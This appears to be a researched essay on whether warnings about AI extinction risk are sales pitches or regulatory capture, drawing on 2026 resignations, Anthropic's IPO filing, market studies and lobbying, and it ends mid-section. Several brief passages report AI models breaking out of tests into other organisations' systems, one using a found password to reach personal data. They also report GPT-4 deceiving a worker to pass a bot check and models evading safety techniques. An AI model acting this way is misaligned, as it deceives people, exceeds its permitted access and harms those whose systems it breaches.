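# Are AI-Risk Warnings Manipulative, and Are Those Who Believe Them Media-Illiterate?

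## Who warns about advanced AI, and what are they accused of?

Company leaders, researchers, academics and campaigners have publicly warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Critics reply that these AI-risk advocates manipulate the public, mainly by making AI sound so powerful that it must be worth buying. Some critics add that the journalists and readers who take the warnings seriously cannot recognise a sales pitch. Both accusations are years old, but they reached a mass audience in September 2026.

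On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, resigned and explained why on X. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (work on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), publicly agreed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted Hubinger's personal estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade, and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

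That 10% is a judgement. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), researchers can use such a figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while most other people hear a warning serious enough to ground an aircraft.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Coxon's post had 142 million views on X after about a day and a half. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's very similar post about resigning from OpenAI in 2024, and roughly one million for Mrinank Sharma's about resigning from Anthropic in February 2026. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, promised a bill to pause AI development. Lichtenberg is careful about what the numbers prove, and cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea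 of an availability cascade, in which a belief comes to seem plausible because people keep meeting it. A cascade can spread true warnings as easily as false ones, so the larger audience does not make Coxon more credible than Sharma.

The accusation of salesmanship came immediately. Axios reported that many people read Hubinger's post as either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing", since Anthropic was weeks away from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, makes a milder version of the charge in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Serazio thinks a warning can be both alarm and advertisement, "intentional or not", because customers may reasonably assume that a machine able to end civilisation can also handle routine office work.

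### Four kinds of speaker

That charge fits some speakers better than others, and company leaders are the easiest target. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, and his company gains if investors conclude that its models are extraordinarily powerful. Anthropic also used the theme in a July 2026 commercial about asking "hard questions" of AI, which Landymore (2026) described in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*. Critics can call the commercial marketing without claiming hidden motives, because a commercial is marketing whatever its makers believe.

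Employees and former employees are harder to classify. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had left after four months, two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested (become his to keep), and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Leaving then was a costly signal, an act that supports a stated belief because it would be expensive for someone who did not hold it. The signal is imperfect because Coxon still has equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, which would presumably also benefit from a general belief in the power of AI. Hubinger backed the warning without leaving, and so sent no signal of this kind. Leaving so soon can make Coxon look more sincere, but also less expert. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, thinks four months was far too short for him to have learned much about the company.

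Academics with no stake in an AI company have no product to promote by warning about AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the techniques behind current AI, is the usual example. Academics can still want attention or funding, and some of them campaign. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, founded a nonprofit that seeks an indefinite international moratorium on AI development.

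Critics of campaign groups tend to object to their methods. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, calls two films by Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology "designed to be manipulative and dishonest". Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* lists influential "doomers", a mostly hostile label for people who think AI may well cause catastrophe, and places OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, under "AI Panic Marketing". The same article criticises Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote in *TIME* that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Altman sells AI, whereas Yudkowsky wants nobody to build advanced AI at all. Yudkowsky does have a book to sell, but a critic who calls him a marketer for the industry has to argue that he helps it unintentionally.

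### A short history of the warnings

In testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, published on openparliament.ca, Krueger called the story of a corporate PR stunt "demonstrably false" because the worry about extinction goes back decades. He granted that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype a product. The dates support him on the idea's origin. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the book that did most to spread the idea, in 2014. In February 2015, months before co-founding OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Even Richard Seymour's hostile Jacobin article, *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), counts such fears among the reasons for founding OpenAI. Companies may still have found the idea useful later.

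*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records earlier claims, most of them aimed at Elon Musk, that public warnings about AI were news manipulation or a way to raise sales. It answers that Musk had given $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone made the charge. The gift is decent evidence that Musk's worry was real, but it shows much less about whether his later warnings also helped his companies.

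The warnings became a public issue in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called in an open letter for a six-month pause in developing more powerful systems. Signatories included Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. In May Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, left Google to speak freely about the danger. At the end of that month hundreds of experts and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Hinton, Bengio and well over a hundred professors. Press reports focused on the executives, and some people soon suspected that the warnings were public relations or a push for self-serving regulation. The signatories may not all have meant the same thing. Morris (2026),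 in *VET*, suggests that some wanted only to tell policymakers that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long time.

After that, the warnings increasingly came from inside the companies. Leike left OpenAI in 2024 and wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". In July 2026, after reports that two of OpenAI's models had got out of a closed test, more than 1,100 people working at leading AI companies called on Washington to back ways of controlling how fast AI develops. By Lichtenberg's count, Coxon's post was at least the fifth notable exit or mass statement of this kind since 2023.

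### The accusations and their vocabulary

Most of these people are warning about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Their critics make five main accusations:

- The warnings sell AI, because a technology that could end the world sounds like one worth a great deal of money.
- They invite rules that suit the companies already in front, which is a form of regulatory capture, the shaping of rules by an industry or some of its firms for their own benefit.
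- They distract people from harms that AI does now, such as pollution, disinformation and damage to workers.
- Campaigners frighten or mislead people into agreement when they ought to persuade them openly.
- Journalists repeat the warnings without checking them, and the public believes what it reads.

Critics rarely separate these accusations. Bode makes four of the five within a few paragraphs. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, calls apocalyptic talk a well-tried way to build market hype and steer regulation, and says it hides present harms. Each accusation needs its own evidence, because a warning could raise a company's share price without leading to favorable laws, or lead to such laws without distracting anyone from present harms. Scholars have done little to sort this out. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found plenty of such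 criticism in the media but hardly any academic work that develops it systematically.

Critics often call these warnings "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, who studies science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term in a 2021 essay, and Jacobin quotes his definition of it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". It applies to critics who take a maker's boasts at face value and then object to the consequences. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that cannot do what their makers claim, gives the example of emotion AI, software that supposedly reads people's feelings. Campaigners who attack it for being dangerously good at reading feelings strengthen the manufacturers' claim that it can read them at all.

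By 2026 the word had shifted from describing an outsider's mistake to describing an insider's tactic. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, uses it for exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of one's own technology. Anyone who uses the word in either sense assumes that this power is exaggerated. Jones has grounds for saying so about emotion AI, but the power of the most advanced systems is in dispute, so a critic who applies the word to them still needs to argue the point. Seymour does so in Jacobin, arguing that a language model is a fixed mathematical function with no goals of its own, so people who fear its goals mistake a regularity in its behaviour for a cause. An AI-risk advocate could answer that harmful behaviour does damage whether or not "goal" is the right name for what produces it.

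Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, unlike open persuasion. A claim is not manipulative just because it frightens people, and a sincere warning that gives its reasons does not become manipulative if a company's share price rises.

### What critics say about the audience

Media literacy is the ability to find, analyse and evaluate media messages, including who made them and why. The words "media illiteracy" seem to be rare in print, though it is easy to infer from the criticism that believers in AI risk lack media literacy. Critics more often write about credulity and uncritical repetition, and they blame journalists before readers. Jones complains that reporters "parrot" round numbers such as 10% or 20% and seldom ask for evidence. Bode thinks the US press likes doomsday stories because they bring clicks without challenging anyone wealthy.

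Tenbarge and Jones are gentler with ordinary readers. After Tenbarge shared a sceptical thread about Coxon, she received many messages from anxious people and from people who could not see why an industry would advertise its own power to kill everyone. She calls that confusion fair and tries to explain the industry's motive. Jones thinks the public has become more suspicious of the industry and no longer knows what to believe, which is nearly the opposite of gullibility.

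People who dismiss every warning as marketing are accused of poor judgment in turn. The writer Andrew Doyle thinks earlier prophets of doom have left audiences so jaded that they dismiss people with formidable credentials. Much of the disagreement is about how much to trust insiders. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. Axios points out that the same people see models weeks before the public does, along with early data on later ones. Both can be right, because insiders may know more than anyone else and also have more reason to slant their account. A reader who considers only one of these facts will trust insiders too much or too little.

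People who dismiss the warnings can also be careless about the facts. Bode says Coxon believes that software has already "gone sentient". But the passages of the resignation post that Axios quoted are a forecast of what AI could do by the end of the decade, and a reader can reject that forecast without treating it as a claim about consciousness.

Meredith Ringel Morris, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, built a framework for sorting such talk. It is called VET, after its three dimensions. Valence is how good or bad a speaker thinks AI is, effectiveness is how capable they think it is, and trajectory is how fast they expect its abilities, adoption and effects to grow. Morris uses them to pick out four common positions in American media:

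| Position | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | positive | strong | fast |
| Doom | negative | strong | fast |
| Denial | negative | weak | slow |
| Normalcy | neutral to positive | moderate | slow |

Hype and Doom differ only in whether they present AI's effects as good or bad. The criti-hype charge is right that a listener who ignores the moral of a doom story is left with a sales pitch for AI, and Morris herself suspects that such stories lead some people to overtrust it. But she criticizes Denial at least as strongly. In her view, it damages AI literacy (an understanding of what AI is, how it works and how it is changing) by encouraging people to ignore a technology that plainly does useful work. She faults Normalcy for complacency, and cites the AI companies' growing use of AI to speed up their own research. Jones, by contrast, says there is no evidence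 at all of AI improving itself.

VET cannot settle how likely the catastrophes in Doom stories are. Morris describes them as extremely unlikely, and Hubinger would disagree. VET also sorts claims by their content, without accounting for who makes them or what the speaker stands to gain.

### Four questions that the quarrel runs together

Most of the arguing is about those missing matters, and the people involved are often answering different questions, such as whether a speaker is sincere, whether the speaker gains from the warning, whether the warning is true, and whether the audience judges it competently.

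Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested, which gives people a reason to think he is sincere. But he still has OpenAI equity, and Anthropic may profit from a reputation for frightening power whether or not he wanted it to, so his leaving doesn't show that nobody gains from his warnings. People have also given up money for mistaken beliefs before, so his doing so doesn't show whether AI will kill people. That depends on what future systems can do and how well their makers can control them.

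The better critics already partly separate the questions of sincerity, gain and truth. Seymour, in Jacobin, does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith, but still calls the warnings a sales pitch and argues separately that they are false. Serazio also calls them a pitch but allows that the risks can be real.

Whether readers judge the warnings competently is a separate question, because a person can reach a correct belief for bad reasons. Suppose one reader believed Coxon's post because they saw it everywhere, and another dismissed it because Anthropic was about to sell shares. One of them may well be right about AI, though neither examined the reasons for thinking it dangerous or safe.

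## Do AI companies gain by calling their products dangerous?

Critics who call AI-risk warnings a sales pitch usually treat the companies' gain as obvious. They can plausibly explain how a warning could make a company money, but they have hardly any evidence that one has. The little evidence available suggests that talk of danger appeals more to investors than to customers, and that investors value AI's power rather than the possibility that it will kill everyone.

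### How a warning could sell AI

In this account, when an insider announces that the technology could end civilisation, listeners conclude that it must be extraordinarily capable, because a weak program could not do so much harm. They expect anything that capable to do valuable work as well, so investors pay more for a share of the company, businesses buy before their competitors do, and ambitious engineers want to join. Serazio adds that companies need this help because AI is very expensive to build, its business model is still speculative, and the investment pays off only if people let AI into most of their working and private lives.

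Seymour argues in Jacobin that AI insiders use the risk itself as their reason to build. They say that if conscientious people hold back, worse people will get there first. A frightened investor who accepts this has a reason to fund the conscientious company. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (March 2026) similarly argues that talk of danger reinforces the idea that only a few companies can build AI safely. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) adds that because nobody knows when artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly any mental task) will arrive, its promises and threats can hold investors' attention far longer than an ordinary product launch could.

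Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the BBC that such warnings belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). The best concrete example comes from Quanta Magazine (2026). In 2023 OpenAI published a system card (a document on a model's training, failures and safety problems) for GPT-4. It included the often-retold story of GPT-4 tricking a human worker into solving an online test designed to keep out bots. OpenAI left out the prompts and interventions people had used to help the model, which misled readers whatever the motive. Quanta suggests that the motive was perhaps "the best advertising money can't buy", since companies publish these cards voluntarily. This is a guess, and Quanta gives no sign that the story won OpenAI any customers.

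*Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) examines the hype around chatbots, drawing on the websites of six chatbots, statements by prominent technology figures, and *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024. Bareis found four ingredients in the hype: talk of apocalypse or salvation, claims that chatbots are sources of knowledge, panic about their uncanny behaviour, and stories of a battle between technology giants. ChatGPT gained 100 million users in about two months, but a study of texts cannot show how much of that growth came from talk of doom and how much from the product itself. The technology figures Bareis studied also include Bengio and Hinton, who were not selling a chatbot.

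The weakest step in the account is the inference that a dangerous product is a valuable one, because "dangerous" covers very different things. A warning that AI will take office jobs comes close to describing what an employer would be buying. Willison (2025) quotes the writer Cory Doctorow's version of the promise to investors, which doesn't mention extinction: AI will do your job, your boss will fire you, and your boss and the AI company will split your salary. A warning that a model may deceive its makers or escape their control is much harder to sell, since most businesses want software that follows instructions.

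In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport accuses the companies of "doom trolling" and asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, but that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. The comparison makes the companies look absurd, but it also unintentionally suggests that their warnings would hurt sales, because nobody would buy the truck. A critic can answer that a truck that bursts into flames is defective, whereas a dangerous AI would be dangerous because it works. That seems right for AI that criminals could misuse, but less right for AI that disobeys its owner.

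### Do the warnings come when companies need money?

If companies warn in order to raise money, their warnings should cluster around fundraising, and some of Anthropic's do. In January 2026 Dario Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay in which he set out to map the risks of AI and plan against them. He rejected "doomerism", by which he meant both fatalism and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. The next month Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. On 1 June it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. That same month it published the report that provoked Newport, on AI that improves itself beyond human control. A little over a week after the draft was submitted, the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes asked what could justify a valuation of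 $965 billion (Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*).

People who reject the sales-pitch theory have a counterexample. In October 2024, when Anthropic was also looking for money, Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a very optimistic essay about what AI could do for health, poverty and peace. He would have chosen another subject if he had been marketing the company and thought that doom raised money. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a critical study of such essays, lists the reasons Amodei gave there for having said so little about benefits before. He thought he had more leverage over risks, and he wanted to avoid grandiosity, science-fiction baggage and the appearance of propaganda. The last reason shows that he worried about misleading people, but also that he knew a chief executive sounds more credible when talking about risks than when praising the product.

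The dates each side cites don't prove much, because Anthropic raises money so often that almost anything it publishes will fall near a funding round. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total raised since the company's founding in 2021 at $141 billion. A fair test would count every warning over several years, compare the months around fundraising with the rest, and exclude speakers whose timing the company did not choose, such as Coxon. It is harder to say whether Hubinger should be excluded, since he stayed at Anthropic. But US law restricts how a company may promote its shares between filing and sale, so it would be odd for the company to plan a viral post about extinction for those weeks.

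### Companies that do not warn

Companies with hazardous products usually keep quiet about the hazard. A reader replying on Newport's website gave the example of the oil companies, which worked hard to hide what they knew. If talk of danger sold AI, the whole industry would probably be doing it.

Many AI companies do not call their products dangerous. Meta is the clearest case. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* records that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, dismissed much of the talk about AI's dangers as speculative and somewhat futuristic. Yann LeCun, for years the company's chief AI scientist, has repeatedly mocked "doomers". The French company Mistral and China's DeepSeek have not made extinction part of their public image either. Elon Musk's xAI does not belong on this list, though defenders of the warnings often include it. Whatever xAI's own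 announcements contain, Musk, its founder, is one of the best-known people warning about AI risk. Jacobin quotes him from OpenAI's early days saying that AI "could render humanity extinct".

The simple theory, that calling AI dangerous is good business for anyone who sells it, looks wrong, but each company's message does suit its own business. Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek built much of their reputation on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, and a company that gives its models away has good reason to deny that they are dangerous. Anthropic sells access to models that it keeps under its own control, and presents itself as the careful one. A cynic would predict this pattern, but it would also appear if worried people had founded careful companies and unworried people had founded open ones. Either way, a company's silence about danger is no more disinterested than a warning.

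### Do warnings raise valuations or sales?

Some facts fit the theory. On 19 November 2026, ten weeks after the biggest extinction scare so far, Anthropic sold shares in the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. The Associated Press reported that the first day's trading left the company worth roughly $1.75 trillion, more than four times its February valuation. The scare clearly did not ruin the sale, but it is hard to tell whether it helped, because Anthropic's business was also growing very fast. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, and calls that growth disappointing.

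*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* looks at an earlier boom, in 2023, when funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion while talk of existential risk was also growing. The paper found no evidence that the talk had brought in the money, and suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused both. One of its authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so a reader may want to discount this conclusion a little. But the simpler explanation is still a good one, and anyone who thinks the talk attracted the funding needs to provide some evidence.

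Share prices ought to supply that evidence. In an event study, researchers compare prices just before and just after some kind of news, to see what the news was worth. None of the studies here did this for warnings about catastrophe, though three came near it:

- Campos-Martins (2024), in *Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices*, looked for days that shook the shares of large AI-related US companies without shaking the rest of the market. The causes were acquisitions, product launches, new versions and regulation.
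- *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compared companies whose shares rise and fall strongly with AI stocks to companies whose shares do not. The first group's extra returns were larger around major model releases.
- Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles on AI risk by the type of risk and asked whether shares sensitive to each type of news earned unusual returns.

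Shen's study comes closest to the question. The sorting produced usable daily measures for four types of risk: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. It did not produce one for news about AI safety failures, the category nearest to loss of control. Only misinformation news made a reliable difference to returns. The shares most sensitive to it earned about half a percent a month more than the least sensitive, after standard adjustments for risk. Even this difference seems to have little to do with fear, because the peaks in "misinformation" news came mainly from stories about AI laws and voluntary safety commitments. Shen thinks investors were responding to how clear AI policy was.

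These results suggest that investors care about products and rules. They cannot rule out that warnings help the companies that give them, because Anthropic and OpenAI had no publicly traded shares in the years these researchers studied. A warning might have raised a private valuation, and the data would not show it. Anthropic now has a daily share price, so researchers can test how the price responds to its next alarming announcement.

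Gloomy claims about AI sometimes move share prices, but in these examples they lowered the prices of other companies' shares. Axios' *AI "hot takes" are becoming a market risk* (2026) reported that DoorDash, Uber, Mastercard and American Express each fell by 4% or more after a "doomsday memo" mentioned them. IBM fell 13% after Anthropic announced a tool for old computer code. If investors who sell these shares also buy shares in AI companies, the sales-pitch theory works well for warnings of economic disruption. It would be a stretch to apply this to warnings of human extinction, because the memo's readers were worried about businesses, not survival.

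Warnings about AI's dangers seem to appeal less to customers than to investors. Axios cites an NBC News poll in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively, and reports that several AI chief executives privately feared a "ban AI" movement by 2028. It concludes that the doom message may be effective for fundraising but frightens consumers. Large business customers may react more like investors, since an executive who expects AI to upend an industry will want to have it first. AI companies also seem to think fear is the wrong approach when they advertise to the public. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. Anthropic's July 2026 commercial about "hard questions" is an exception.

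The sales figures don't support the theory either. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the quarter that included Coxon's resignation. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to stronger rivals, some unpopular models and perhaps the season. His explanation is more convincing than any based on fear, if only because the quarter had just three weeks left when Coxon posted.

### What Anthropic told investors

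Anthropic's prospectus, which it made public on 26 October 2026, allows a more direct check. If warnings of doom were meant to attract investors, a document written for investors would probably contain many of them.

Anthropic warned in its S-1 filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people inside the company share the concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It added that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, the risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing.

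But every company that sells shares has to list its risks, and it has a selfish reason to be thorough. Shareholders who lose money can sue over a danger the company knew about and left out, but they will find it much harder to sue over one it described at length. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), published two days after Coxon resigned, discussed how lawyers would word the end of civilisation as a risk factor. Because lawyers require such warnings, they are poor evidence of either salesmanship or candour.

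Readers also disagree about how strong the warning was. Mills calls the filing "unusually candid". Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes extinction risk very seriously, read the text closely and thought Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated the problem of controlling its models as mostly routine, and played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Mills compares the filing with other companies' filings, while Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere. A sentence saying that AI "could pose" such risks is mild next to Hubinger's 10% or Amodei's 25%. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) makes a different complaint, that nearly all of the filing's discussion of AI risk concerns what might happen to shareholders rather than to everyone else.

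If Mowshowitz is right, the filing counts against the usual form of the sales-pitch theory, because Anthropic toned down the danger of its AI when addressing investors but not its power. By his account, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. Self-improving AI is also what many AI-risk advocates fear most. Investors didn't have to infer the technology's potential power from warnings about its danger, because Anthropic described that power directly.

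Anthropic and the people around it also treated fear of AI as a problem for its IPO. Gizmodo, citing CNBC, reported that the company would present public hostility to AI as a key risk. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares lower because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its mission of developing AI responsibly against shareholders' interests. In September, City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* described the company's efforts to reassure people.

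### Keeping a model back: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

Companies have twice made headlines by declaring a model too dangerous to release, and critics call both cases marketing. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text in fairly convincing prose. It released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Many researchers accused it of courting publicity. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, and during this period, in July, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in the company. OpenAI published the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

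The timing is consistent with the critics' account, but nothing shows that Microsoft invested because of the scare. GPT-2 wrote better than any earlier model, which was reason enough for an investor to be interested. Withholding it is also weak evidence that OpenAI's fear was real, because OpenAI was not selling GPT-2 and so lost very little by holding it back.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available because the model's capabilities had grown so much. It gave access to security researchers instead. A Montreal AI Ethics Institute article treats the announcement as another case of executives calling AI dangerous for their own ends. But the programmer Simon Willison, who is not known for promoting Anthropic, headlined his post on the restriction "sounds necessary to me" (Willison).

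Mythos is a better test than GPT-2 because Anthropic had millions of customers who might have paid for it. Anthropic's claim about Mythos was also easier to check. Security researchers with access could test whether the model found serious flaws in software, whereas OpenAI's worry about GPT-2 concerned what people might do with it in the future. But Anthropic may have given up less revenue than it seems. In an interview for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes said that computing capacity can be a bottleneck for the company. A company short of capacity loses less revenue by keeping a large model from the public.

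Calling a model dangerous can also hurt the company that makes it. By June the US government had imposed an export control on Anthropic's models, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company had sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against it. If officials imposed the control because they believed Anthropic's warning, the warning backfired. But the government was already feuding with the company, so officials may have had other motives.

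### What the warnings and disclosures have cost

That feud is the largest commercial cost on record, although it had little to do with extinction. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. By June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and that an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. This is decent evidence that Anthropic is willing to lose money for some of its principles, but not that it expects a catastrophe.

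Anthropic also told investors that its views on safety could bring it "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Companies list many risks that never materialise, but this one was plausible. When Coxon resigned, some members of Congress were already pushing to ban superintelligent AI outright, according to Hajdari (2026). A company that issued warnings only as marketing would be encouraging a ban that could hurt its business.

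Reporting actual incidents has also led to legal trouble. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that during a test its AI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had got into other organisations' real systems during security tests, and that one had used a password it found to gain administrator access and open someone's personal information. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. In early December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned formal investigations of both companies.

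These costs count against the view that every alarming report from an AI company is an advertisement. But they resulted from what the models did, and the companies may have had little choice about disclosing it, since the victims could have gone public themselves. Outsiders can also check some incident reports, which they can't do with a forecast about the end of the decade. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face break-in and published its own account.

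### Have the people who warn paid for it?

Defenders of the warnings also reply more generally that the people giving them have made sacrifices for their beliefs. They usually begin by noting that the worry is much older than Bostrom's book. The mathematician I. J. Good described machines improving themselves in an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. The claim in the standfirst of Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry itself imposed the extinction story is therefore wrong if it means that the industry invented the story.

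Defenders also point to the companies' spending on safety research. Some of that money surely reflects real concern, but much of the research would be worth paying for anyway. A model that follows instructions and resists misuse is easier to sell to a bank, and a safety team is good for the company's image. Spending is good evidence of concern only when it buys nothing the company would otherwise want. Delaying a profitable model while rivals catch up would also be good evidence, but Anthropic has been frank about the limits of what it will do. Mowshowitz takes its prospectus to mean that it will let outside evaluators in but will not slow down alone. Mills noted that Anthropic admits its models might advance faster than its safety measures.

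Staff who gave up money are much better evidence. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, believing that this would cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep the shares, but he did not know that when he refused. Coxon left before his Anthropic shares vested. It is very hard to explain either man's warnings as marketing. However, both were criticising their employers, so their sacrifices are not evidence about the motives of the executives who stayed.

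### Can a company believe the warning and keep building?

Newport thinks the executives are in the wrong whether or not they believe their own warnings, and that he can judge this without any financial evidence. If they believe their products may cause a catastrophe, he argues, they should stop building them at once and put everything they have into stopping the other companies. If they don't believe it, he thinks they are profiting from the anxiety of millions.

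The argument is effective, but it leaves out what many insiders say they believe, which is that somebody will build this technology regardless and it is better if they do it themselves. They could be wrong, and the belief is very convenient for shareholders, but people often hold convenient beliefs sincerely. Bareis describes another possibility, borrowed from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, in which a technology's promoters are neither honest nor lying because they do not much care whether what they say is true.

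Executives who were worried, self-deceived, indifferent or lying could all publish the same essay on AI risk a month before a funding round, and their companies' valuations would rise by the same amount. Their behaviour would differ only when the warning lost them money, and so far the clearest examples of that come from people who have left their companies.

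## Do the warnings win friendly laws or distract from present harms?

Warnings that don't help sell AI could still help AI companies in Washington. Critics say the warnings lead to laws that protect the biggest AI companies from competition, and that they draw attention away from the harm AI already does. Anthropic's lobbying gives some support to the first accusation, though not to the version its best-known proponent makes, and much of the industry has spent heavily to oppose the laws AI-risk advocates want. Experiments on ordinary people count against the second accusation, but hardly anyone has tested it on lawmakers or funders.

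### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a kind of alliance that often produces regulation. His example was laws against Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more illegal liquor when legal shops were closed. A politician could vote for the ban, quote the Baptists and please both groups. The bootleggers didn't need to deceive the Baptists or even speak to them, and the Baptists could be both sincere and right about alcohol.

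The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the idea of "Baptists and bootleggers" to AI in 2023. His Baptists were people who sincerely fear AI, and his bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation shut out startups and open-source competitors.

Licensing and testing rules could favour large companies because much of the cost of complying is fixed. Suppose a safety audit costs $5 million. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue spends 0.05% of it on the audit, while a startup with $10 million spends 50%. Large companies can also better afford to wait for a licence, and regulators may base the rules on what those companies already do.

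An industry can also capture regulation by keeping it weak. In a 2024 study, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy, who worried mainly about industry influence leading to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favour some goals over others. Fifteen of the 17 named agenda-setting as a way companies get what they want. These are experts' opinions, not measurements of influence, but they suggest that critics who look only for strict rules will miss much of the problem.

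### David Sacks's charge against Anthropic

The most prominent accuser is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House "AI czar" when he wrote on X in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had provoked Sacks, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

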